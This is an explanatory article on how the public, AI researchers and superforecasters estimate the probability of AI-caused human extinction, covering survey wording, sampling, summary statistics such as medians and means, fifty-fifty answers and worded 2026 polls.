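# Public and expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

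## What is being estimated, and who is asked?

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are the numbers people give when asked how likely artificial intelligence is to wipe out humanity or do harm on a comparable scale. Pollsters ask the general public, academics ask AI researchers, and the organisers of forecasting tournaments ask people with a record of predicting other things well. The subject reached a wide audience in 2023, when many prominent AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

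The published estimates are inconsistent. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and estimated a median answer of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% from AI researchers who were asked that autumn for the probability of extinction or a comparably bad outcome, with no date specified. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Its medians were 2% for a sample of the public, 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record, according to *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with one of the organisers.

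Depending on the study, the public appears either three times as worried as the researchers or slightly less worried than the experts. Some of the disagreement is probably real, and some comes from differences in the questions and samples.

### Which catastrophe, by when, and on what condition

Extinction means the death of all or nearly all humans. The tournament's organisers counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. They used "global catastrophe" for a much milder outcome, one that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that threshold is about 800 million deaths. Severe disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control of its future but survives, and its definition involves no deaths.

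The choice of outcome affects both the size of the estimates and the gap between groups. For all causes together, not only AI, the tournament's experts gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was therefore about twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and six times theirs for extinction. Other surveys use even looser definitions. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, defines a "global risk" in its *Topline questionnaire* as an event that could have a significant negative impact on at least 10% of the world's population. Such an event need not kill anyone, so a deep enough recession might qualify.

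The researchers' question in 2023 covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects machines to run the world permanently without killing anyone should answer that question with a high number and the Rethink Priorities question with zero. Because the researchers' question covers more bad outcomes and a longer period, a consistent person's answer to it cannot be lower. The difference between the questions therefore cannot explain why the public's figure is higher. If anything, asking both groups the same question should widen the gap. This assumes that people respond to such differences in wording, which is doubtful. Grace and colleagues gave a separate group of researchers the same question with a limit of 100 years, and the median was still 5%.

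Deadlines can still matter a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The worried group put that risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The wider set of outcomes must explain some of the change, but Karger thinks the two groups disagreed largely about timing.

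Then there is the condition. A survey can ask how likely AI is to cause extinction, or how likely extinction is *if* someone builds AI of a certain power. Grace and colleagues included a question of the conditional sort. They told researchers to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes running from extremely good to extremely bad. The two sorts of answer are linked by a simple product, provided that weaker AI poses no threat of extinction:

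P(extinction from AI) = P(powerful AI is built) × P(extinction, given that it is built)

A person who thinks such machines have a 40% chance of being built by 2100, and that extinction by that date has a 10% chance if they are, should answer 4% to the unconditional question and 10% to the conditional one. Comparing that 10% with someone else's 4% answer to the unconditional question would make the two people appear to disagree even if their views were the same.

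The informal term "P(doom)" leaves all of these choices unstated. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say it typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. They write the probability conditional on "transformative AI" (TAI) as p(doom|TAI), where TAI can outperform people at every economically valuable task. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, uses the term to mean the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. This is broader, at least under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. That definition includes outcomes in which people survive but are permanently locked into a drastically worse state.

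*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known individuals, ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to below 0.01% for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, and warns that the meaning of "doom" varies. The paper itself omits part of a definition when it reports that AI researchers gave "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The researchers were asked about extinction *or* severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%.

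### A probability for something that has never happened

According to Karger, statistics on causes of death show that an American's odds of dying from a bee or wasp sting are around 1 in 50,000. That probability is a frequency, calculated from a count of deaths. Human extinction has never happened and can happen only once, so its probability can't be calculated this way. A 5% estimate for extinction by 2100 is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes it will happen. Someone who gives that estimate thinks extinction is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of twenty.

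A person's subjective probabilities still have to be consistent with each other. Extinction by 2050 cannot be more likely than extinction by 2100, and extinction from AI cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes. Accuracy is harder to check. For ordinary forecasts, one can collect every event to which a forecaster gave a 10% chance and see whether about one in ten happened. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that this check fails here because feedback on accuracy is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened, and most people who answer a question about 2100 will be dead before their answers can be scored.

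### Median, mean and mode

Surveys reduce hundreds of these beliefs to one figure, such as the mode, median or mean. Suppose five people give the chance of extinction as 1%, 1%, 15%, 33% and 80%. The mode, the most common answer, is 1%. The median, the middle answer when all five are sorted, is 15%. The mean, the total divided by five, is 26%.

These match the values that Rethink Priorities reported for American adults (its mode was "approximately 1%"), so the same survey can be summarized with three quite different figures. The mean is the most sensitive to a few extreme answers. If the most worried of the five lowers their estimate from 80% to 30%, the mean falls from 26% to 16% and the median does not change.

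The choice between median and mean also affects comparisons between groups. The researchers in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The public's median is three times theirs, but its mean is only about 1.6 times theirs, because the researchers also included a minority who gave very high answers. Comparing the public's mean with the researchers' median would give a misleading fivefold gap.

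### Who answers

A representative sample of the public matches the population in its make-up. The textbook method is to draw names or addresses at random, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. Many pollsters instead survey the people they can reach and adjust the results afterwards. In the simplest adjustment, if people over 65 make up 10% of the respondents but 20% of the population, each respondent over 65 counts double. GovAI reports its questionnaire results both as raw percentages and as percentages weighted to match American adults.

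Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate version called multilevel regression and poststratification. It started with 2,503 people from Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept the 2,407 who consented, answered and passed attention checks. It modelled how answers varied with traits such as age, sex, race, income, education, party and state. It then predicted an answer for each combination of traits and averaged the predictions, weighting each by how common that combination is among American adults. The 15% is therefore an estimate for all American adults rather than a direct tally of the 2,407 responses.

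Such an adjustment corrects only for the traits included in the model. If people who join survey platforms worry more about AI than other people of the same age, education and politics, the adjusted results will still overstate public worry. Rethink Priorities tried an alternative weighting that accounted for how often people use the internet, and it made little difference. But an online poll cannot reach adults who never go online, who made up about 7% of American adults in a 2021 Pew Research Center estimate.

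An opt-in online sample without this adjustment represents only the people who chose to take part. For *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism posted a survey on the platform Positly in July 2018 and analysed 395 responses. About 55% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and the survey was titled "Risk to humanity", which may have attracted people already interested in the subject. The tournament's public sample was also of this kind, with several hundred people from Prolific. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* calls them "educated public participants", and Grace and colleagues describe them as college graduates. The public estimates of 2% and 15% therefore come from different groups of people.

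*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of an audience at Harvard University, illustrates how much self-selection can affect estimates. Its first question was adapted from the one for AI researchers. Before the event began, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers. The audience also chose among bands while the researchers typed a number, the audience's question had an added qualification, and more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but self-selection seems the most likely explanation because the audience chose to attend an event on AI risk.

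"Domain experts" are people whom a study recruits for their professional knowledge, and studies differ in what knowledge they require. Grace and colleagues recruited people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues. They collected about 21,800 names, found working email addresses for 18,459 of them, and received 2,778 responses (15%). They offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that it would not appeal mainly to people with strong views on risk. They also checked whether the choice to respond had biased the results and found no sign of a large bias. Grace and colleagues point out that these respondents know AI research but are not known to be especially good at forecasting.

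*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's experts as typically people from university departments, research laboratories and think tanks who worked on the risks in question. They included specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics, so "the experts" are a wider group than the AI experts behind the 3%. They had also volunteered for a months-long exercise. About 42% of the experts, against 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, according to a passage of the tournament report that a reader quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Many in that movement regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, so the recruitment may have raised the expert figures, though it is not known by how much.

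A superforecaster is someone, of any profession, with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose government-funded tournaments asked volunteers for probabilities on questions that events would soon settle, and compared the forecasts with what happened. The questions usually run for two years or less, and many concern geopolitics or economics. A good record on them shows skill at weighing evidence and assigning sensible probabilities, but that skill may not carry over to questions about a technology that does not yet exist and a date more than seventy years away.

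### Three questions

The groups' estimates can be compared once the outcome, deadline and response format are specified. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found specialists more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and researchers agree on the direction of this difference. It is much less clear how the public compares with these two groups.

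Lay estimates may not be meant literally. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who answer in percentages may not understand well what different percentages imply, and it expected answers to depend heavily on the wording and the options available. A person who types 15% may hold a considered belief that the chance is roughly one in seven, or may mean "unlikely, but not impossible" and have picked a number that sounds about right.

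Neither a match nor a gap between public and expert estimates shows where public concern comes from. Rethink Priorities ran its poll shortly after the 2023 statement and showed the statement to respondents, so the public may have been repeating the experts. The tournament's 2% and 3% are consistent with that, but two groups can reach similar small percentages without either having listened to the other. The public's 15% is compatible with people ignoring AI researchers or hearing only the most alarmed ones.

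## What numbers do members of the public give, and how are they spread?

When pollsters ask the public for the percentage chance of human extinction, many people answer 0% or 1%, and a minority answer 50% or more. The median falls in between and varies across surveys. For extinction from AI over roughly the next century, two polls from March 2023 imply a median near 1% among people with an opinion, while a Rethink Priorities survey that June found a median of 15%.

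### Extinction from any cause

The most detailed figures on how such answers are spread come from a July 2018 survey about extinction in general, run by an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its 395 participants were Americans from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They typed the percent chance that "humans will be wiped out in the next 50 years", and did the same for 100 and 500 years, in random order. Some saw "go extinct" instead of "be wiped out", which made no significant difference.

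| Horizon | Mode | Median | Mean | Share answering 0% | Share answering 1% | Share answering 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0% | 1% | 8% | 34% | 19% | 6% |
| 100 years | 0% | 5% | 16% | 20% | 12% | 13% |
| 500 years | 10% | 20% | 29% | 7% | 9% | 30% |

For the 50-year horizon, just over half the sample answered 0% or 1%. The median was 1%, but a few very high answers raised the mean to 8%. The 6% of people who answered 50% or more contributed at least 3 of those 8 percentage points. At longer horizons, fewer people answered 0% and more gave high answers.

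Probably few of the people who answered 0% meant that extinction is impossible. Only 5% of the sample gave an answer between 0% and 1% to the 50-year question, and fewer did so for the longer horizons. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand had to type 0.1, and many such people may have typed a whole number instead, as the study's author suspected. So the answers do peak near zero, but the peak doesn't show how many people rule extinction out.

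The choice between median and mean also changes how these people seem to think the risk is spread over time. The medians imply a 95% chance of surviving the first century and an 80% chance of surviving all five. Dividing 0.80 by 0.95 gives an 84% chance of surviving the last four centuries, or a risk of about 4% in each, close to the 5% in the first. The same calculation on the means gives 16% in the first century and about 4% in each later one, so the risk seems concentrated in the first. This is partly because very pessimistic people raise the mean a lot but can add little for later centuries. Someone who gives 90% for the next century can add at most 10 points for the following four.

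After each answer, participants also rated their confidence in it from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"). Median confidence was 80 for the 50-year estimate, 65 for 100 years and 57 for 500, and the most common rating was 100 for all three. These ratings are surprisingly high for estimates reaching up to 500 years ahead, and they are some evidence against participants having chosen their numbers arbitrarily. But 49 participants volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never think about the subject. It is also unclear what being totally sure of a 1% chance means, and some may simply have been sure that humanity would survive.

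Earlier studies show how unstable the median can be. Spencer Greenberg ran several on Mechanical Turk in 2017, in which people chose from a list of eighteen answers, six of them below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people answered the same question about the next 50 years, and their medians were 1% and 0.00001%, five orders of magnitude apart. The means across his studies all fell between 11% and 18%. Changing the low answers from 1% to 0.00001% hardly affects the mean, because both are tiny compared with the high answers.

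The share of people who give high estimates also varies between surveys. Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia in 2013, and 24% put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more. The share in the 2018 survey was 13%.

### Extinction from AI

In March 2023 the polling company Public First asked 2,003 adults in the UK and 2,052 in the US how probable it was that advanced AI could cause human extinction within a hundred years. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports the UK answers, and an American edition with the same title (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023) reports the US answers.

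In both countries about half of those who expressed an opinion put the probability below 1 in 100, so the median is close to 1%. Of those with an opinion, 27% of the British and 26% of the Americans put it at 10% or higher. The summaries of the two reports give lower shares, 21% and 19%, which seem to be percentages of all participants. If so, about 22% of the British sample and 27% of the American sample gave no estimate.

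Public First also asked people who thought extinction highly unlikely for their reasons. In the UK, only 12% of them said that advanced AI would not be developed within the century, and 61% said that something else was more likely to destroy human civilisation. The American figures were 9% and 53%. Few of these low answers, then, come from doubt that advanced AI will be developed this century.

A single average doesn't show this spread. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, reports on its *Polls and surveys* page that UK citizens give "a 9% probability" of extinction from AI. This figure does not appear in the text that Dupont and colleagues published. It could be a mean calculated from the underlying answers, but about half of the people with an opinion gave a probability below 1%.

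Rethink Priorities ran its poll about extinction by 2100 on 2 and 3 June 2023. People signed up for "A survey about current attitudes", so they are unlikely to have joined because of an interest in AI. The median answer was 15%, the mean was 26%, and the most common answer was about 1%. Using a separate model, Rethink Priorities estimated that 13% of American adults would answer exactly 0%, with a margin of error from 11.1% to 14.6%.

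If, as these figures suggest, 13% of American adults would answer 0% and the rest of the lower half would answer no more than 15%, the lower half contributes at most 5.6 points to the mean of 26%. The upper half must then contribute at least 20.4 points, so its answers must average at least about 41%. A few people answering 100% would not be enough to produce that average.

Heaping, the bunching of answers on round numbers, is harder to establish. The 2018 survey shows it at 0% and 1%, and at 10% for the 500-year question, where 48 people gave that answer. It can't show whether answers also bunch at 50%, because it reports a single share for everyone who answered 50% or more. The published estimates from the June 2023 poll show a peak near 1% and a long tail, but a median, a mean and a mode aren't enough to tell whether that tail is smooth or consists of spikes at 25%, 50% and 75%. Spikes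 seem likely, but this is a presumption. Public First reports shares for whole ranges of answers, so its figures can't show heaping within a range.

The two American polls are hard to reconcile. In March about a quarter of people with an opinion gave 10% or more, and in June at least half of all adults would have given 15% or more. The March question should have drawn the higher answers, because it used "could cause" rather than "would cause" and covered a hundred years rather than the 77 years to 2100. The polls used different panels and adjustment methods. The 2023 statement on extinction risk also came out between them, and Rethink Priorities showed it to its June respondents. Any of these differences could have raised the June answers, and nobody has tested them separately.

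The June 2023 median is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 survey, where the median was 5% for extinction from all causes combined over 100 years. That is a third of the June 2023 median for AI alone over a shorter period, and no one could consistently give both answers. The respondents were different people five years apart, and AI had improved a great deal in the meantime, so opinion may have changed. But the change would have to be large, and it's at least as plausible that people give a threat a higher probability when a survey singles it out.

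Researchers still rely on the June 2023 figures. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list likely causes of extinction. It lists the lack of probability estimates as a limitation and refers readers to the 15% figure from the American poll. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) cites the same poll for the general public's views. Some newer polls measure likelihood in words instead of numbers. In one from early summer 2026, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

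Researchers have already used language models as stand-ins for human respondents, but Kauk's own experiment shows that the models would be a poor replacement for the missing surveys. They give a believable median but almost none of the public's disagreement. Kauk asked 241 models the question used with AI researchers, about extinction or severe disempowerment with no deadline. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The June poll asked a different question, but the public's answers are much more spread out, with half of American adults above 15% and 13% at zero.

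The Harvard audience of March 2026 gave numerical answers in seven bands. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the mean was 50.5% before the event and 56.9% afterwards, with the median one band higher, at 60% to 80%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* calculates the mean by assigning each answer the midpoint of its band, so everyone in the lowest band, "under 5%", counts as 2.5%, including anyone who thinks the chance is one in a million. This can't have affected the Harvard mean much, because so few people gave low answers. It would noticeably inflate the mean in a sample like Public First's, where about half of those with an opinion gave answers below 1%.

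### What people mean by 50%

Long before anyone polled the public about AI, psychologists noticed that when surveys asked people to estimate the probabilities of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or from smoking, the answers had an odd "blip" at 50%. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, ran two studies to find out why. The blip appeared when people could give any number they liked, but disappeared when they answered on a scale with explicit response options. This suggests that the 50s did not express settled beliefs. The paper concludes that some people had used 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying that they had no idea.

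Later papers built on this explanation. Bruine de Bruin (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, looked at what makes the blip larger or smaller. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, described the phrase as an expression of epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from a lack of knowledge) and considered how to redistribute the excess fifties over other values. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. They hypothesized that 50% would reflect not knowing more often than other answers do, especially among people with little education or a poor grasp of numbers.

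An answer of 50% is a very strong claim about extinction if taken literally, and it makes far more sense as a way of saying "I don't know". Someone with no idea might split the probability evenly between extinction and survival, but the same person may have no idea about engineered pandemics or nuclear war either. If each of three independent threats has a 50% chance of ending humanity, the chance that at least one of them does so is 87.5%. Adding a few more unfamiliar threats makes extinction almost certain, purely because the person knows nothing about any of them.

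None of these studies concerned AI, but extinction from AI looks like a good candidate for the blip, since it is unfamiliar, many people think it unlikely, and the June poll asked for a percentage. One could check by comparing the number of people who typed exactly 50 with the numbers who typed 40, 45, 55 or 60. Offering explicit options may not fully prevent the blip. One of the seven bands in the Harvard survey ran from 40% to 60% and was labelled "roughly a coin flip", so people who didn't know could easily have chosen it. The median answer before the event fell in that band, and only 17% of the audience described themselves as very or completely confident in their estimates.

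Fifty-fifty answers could explain some of the gap between the two American polls of 2023, since people with no opinion in March may have resembled people who typed 50 in June. But even if the roughly 27% of Americans who gave Public First no estimate had all answered 50%, about 54% of the sample would still have answered below 10%, so the median would have stayed below 10%.

### Which figure to report

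An invented sample of 100 people shows how much the results depend on answers of 50%. The sample roughly matches the June poll's published figures, but its spike at 50% is an assumption.

| Answer | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 25 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 7 | 6 |

The mode is 1%. When the answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st are both 15%, so the median is 15%. The 100 answers add up to 2,680, so the mean is 26.8%. Many other distributions would produce the same three figures, including some with no spike at 50%.

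If we treat all 22 answers of 50% as "I don't know" and leave them out, the median falls from 15% to 5%, because the 39th and 40th of the remaining 78 answers are both 5%. The mean falls to about 20% (1,580 divided by 78). The median moves so far because only ten of the original 100 people answer between 5% and 25%, while 45 answer 5% or less and 45 answer 25% or more. Leaving out only 11 of the 50% answers would also lower the median to 5%.

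An analyst who drops the 22 people who answered fifty-fifty assumes that they would have answered like everyone else if they had formed a view, but they might not have. If all 22 had said 1%, the median would have fallen to 1% and the mean to about 16%. Correcting for fifty-fifty answers therefore requires evidence about what these people believe, which a follow-up question could provide.

A few answers can change the mode a lot. If two of the people who said 1% had said 50%, the mode would have jumped from 1% to 50%. The median is useful for knowing which estimates a majority would consider too high or too low, but it can mislead as a description of the typical person. Only six people in the invented sample gave the median answer of 15%. The mean is the probability you would end up with, on average, if you adopted the belief of a randomly chosen respondent. It is a reasonable way to pool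 opinions if everyone's number deserves equal weight and everyone meant their number literally, but the second condition is doubtful here.

For many political questions, the share of people at or above a threshold is more useful than any of these. In the invented sample, 90% of people put the risk at 1% or more, 55% at 10% or more, and 35% at 50% or more. At each of these thresholds, a worried person who types 60 counts the same as one who types 90. The share does depend on the threshold, so it's best to report several. It also depends on the people who answer 50%. Without them, the share at 10% or more drops from 55% to 42%, and the share at 50% or more drops from 35% to 17%.

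People who combine forecasts sometimes use the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The geometric mean of odds pools n people's estimates by multiplying their odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, their odds are 1/99 and 1, the square root of the product is about 0.10, and the pooled probability is about 9%. The ordinary mean is 25.5%. If the first person moved from 1% to 0.1%, which is a large change of opinion, the pooled probability would fall to about 3%, but the ordinary mean would fall only to 25.05%.

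This method breaks down if anyone answers 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, which makes the whole product zero, and an answer of 100% makes the formula divide by zero. These answers are too common to ignore. The invented sample has ten zeros and six hundreds, and in the June poll an estimated 13% would answer zero. The usual fix is to replace the extreme answers with slightly less extreme ones. Using 0.1% and 99.9%, the invented sample gives 12.5%. Using one in a million and 99.9999%, it gives 9.8%. If zeros become one in a million and hundreds become 99%, it gives 5.9%. The result therefore depends on what the analyst assumes respondents meant by zero, which their answers don't show. Dropping the extreme answers gives 12.1%, but it excludes 16 people.

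Rethink Priorities rightly recommended showing the whole distribution instead of relying on single figures, and warned that a mean and standard deviation were very unlikely to describe such answers well. If there is room for only two numbers, the median and the share of respondents who answered 10% or higher would be more informative than the median and the mean. The number who answered exactly 50% would also be worth adding.

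### Age, sex and education

The clearest difference is by age, although the evidence for it comes from verbal ratings instead of percentages. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 and within 50 years, on a scale that started at "not at all likely". Respondents were less inclined to think extinction at all likely the older they were. Older people were also much more sceptical that AI would ever become more intelligent than humans, which may explain the difference.

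In the June poll, however, adults aged 18 to 24 were the group most likely to disagree that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though a majority of them still agreed. Young people may think an outcome more likely than older people do but care less about making it a priority. They may also use the low end of a worded scale differently.

The evidence on sex differences is mixed. Women in the April poll were more doubtful than men that AI would surpass human intelligence, but more supportive of a pause in some kinds of AI research. Neither finding shows which sex would give the higher probability of extinction. In Britain in 2024, Elsey and Moss found that men named AI as a likely cause of extinction slightly more often than women did, but the result was also consistent with no difference.

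Education had no clear relationship with naming AI in that British survey. In the American poll of April 2023, people with at most a high-school education were slightly more likely to say that they didn't worry about AI at all. If Bruine de Bruin and Carman are right that less educated people more often answer 50% to mean "I don't know", a less educated group could have a higher mean estimate of the probability than a more educated one without being any more worried.

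## Do worded answers and rankings of threats agree with the numbers?

Pollsters who asked about AI and human survival in 2026 mostly offered worded answers, and the results look far more alarming than the 2023 medians of 1% and 15%. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news outlet Politico from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% answered "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", a total of 63%. The total was 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, with 38% of adults very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.

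Other polls that year worded the question differently. Jain reports how many registered voters said in early summer that extinction from AI was likely. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, taken from 9 to 13 October and described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, measured how many saw a "high risk" of extinction from AI. Early in the year, YouGov asked how concerned people were that a technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* covers an October poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, which an advocacy group for AI regulation co-sponsored. The table lists the results from the lowest share to the highest.

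| Answer counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI is likely | 27% | Jain |
| "High risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Risk that AI destroys humanity is "significant" or "almost certain" | 37% | Anadolu Agency |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov |
| AI could eventually pose a risk to human survival | 60% to 65%, by state | Common Dreams |
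| Risk that AI destroys humanity is at least "moderate" | 63% | Anadolu Agency |
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The share of people who accept a claim generally falls as its wording gets stronger. Between 27% and 37% accept a strong statement such as "likely" or "high risk", and 60% or more accept a weak one. Public First's figures appear in both groups, so its poll shows a fearful majority only if the people who answered "moderate" count as fearful. Politico counted them when it reported that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day", a summary quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But "could" would also fit some of the other 37%, because someone who sees a low risk still thinks AI could destroy humanity.

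### Concern, possibility and probability

A person can agree that AI could eventually pose a risk to survival while giving that risk almost any probability above zero. Concern also depends on how bad the event would be. One common way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply the probability by the size of the loss, which gives the expected harm. A 1% chance that eight billion people die has an expected toll of 80 million deaths, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can reasonably be very concerned about it.

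A respondent might put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, nearly all of it after 2040. She could honestly agree with the statement put to voters in Iowa, tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, call extinction within ten years "not at all likely", and type "1" when asked for a percentage. These answers are consistent, but the first two place her among the worried majority and the last two among the sceptics.

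YouGov's usual question doesn't separate how likely people think extinction from AI is from how bad they think it would be. As worded in *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), it asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". A comment under *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people may answer "very concerned" just to say that this would be very bad.

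Respondents may not separate how likely a threat is from how bad it would be. In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about AI ending the human race and how likely they thought it was. Rethink Priorities reports that 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 17% called it very likely and 27% somewhat likely. If concern reflected badness as well as probability, we would expect concern to be much higher than perceived likelihood. The near-match could be a coincidence, or many people may have used both scales to express the same general unease about AI.

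Telling a pollster that you are concerned is also different from worrying in daily life. Rethink Priorities avoided YouGov's wording in its own poll that April and asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. It estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* had suggested, based on YouGov's 46%, that advocates might no longer need to fear sounding like science fiction, but it added that this took the results at face value.

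People can also have different threats in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Some of the 73% may therefore be thinking mainly of terrorists or hostile governments.

Asking about milder outcomes raises the figures further, or at least makes them harder to use. Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI "very likely" to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. This includes harms far short of extinction and applies only if the safeguards are missing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports on a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but people can have that worry without expecting extinction.

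### Deadlines and answer options

Rethink Priorities estimated from its April 2023 poll that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50. "Not at all likely" was the most common answer. In the same month, 44% answered "very" or "somewhat" likely to a YouGov question that set no deadline. In May, Reuters reported that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilization (*AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023).

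American opinion can't have swung this much in a few weeks without some very large event. The deadline could account for much of the difference between the first two polls. Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 0.3% chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, and that this never changes. The chance of extinction within n years is then

P(n) = 1 − 0.997ⁿ

which is about 3% for 10 years, 14% for 50 years and 78% for 500. The same person could honestly answer "not at all likely" to the first question, "slightly likely" to the second and "very likely" to a question with no deadline. Rethink Priorities made the same point about YouGov's question, that people may have been thinking of the very distant future. Politico's "eventually" leaves the same room.

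The answer options also matter. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" between "not at all" and "moderately", which suits people who think the chance is small but real. Its 22% excludes them. With YouGov's options, some of them might have settled for "somewhat likely" and ended up in the 44%. People also take cues from where an answer sits on a scale. "Moderate" tends to mark the middle, so someone without much of a view may choose it. The two polls differ in both deadline and options, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from each.

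### Why "moderate risk" has no percentage

Worded answers are hard to translate into numbers because people can mean different probabilities by the same phrase. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in a 1964 essay that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. His colleagues had agreed on the phrase, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance. Members of the public answering an online poll have much less in common than these professionals, who had discussed the wording together, so their meanings probably vary at least as much.

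"Risk" is even harder to interpret, because people use it for the size of a loss as well as its probability. They would call a 2% chance of rain a low risk, but a 2% chance of dying in a routine operation a high one. Two respondents who think extinction is equally likely can therefore choose opposite ends of Politico's scale, if one judges the probability as they would for rain and the other as they would for surgery.

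One could still try to infer what probability "moderately likely" stands for by comparing polls taken close together. In April 2023, 22% of adults thought extinction from AI within 50 years at least moderately likely. If beliefs were the same in other polls that spring, the phrase should start at the lowest probability given by the most worried 22%. In Public First's American poll that March, 26% of people with an opinion gave 10% or more, so the cut-off would be around 10% or a little higher. In Rethink Priorities' June poll, at least half of adults would have given 15% or more, and the cut-off for the most worried 22% is probably much higher. It is 50% in the invented sample that imitates the June results. "Moderately likely" could therefore mean 10% or 50%, depending on which numerical poll one trusts. Even these figures are rough, because the numerical polls had deadlines longer than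 50 years.

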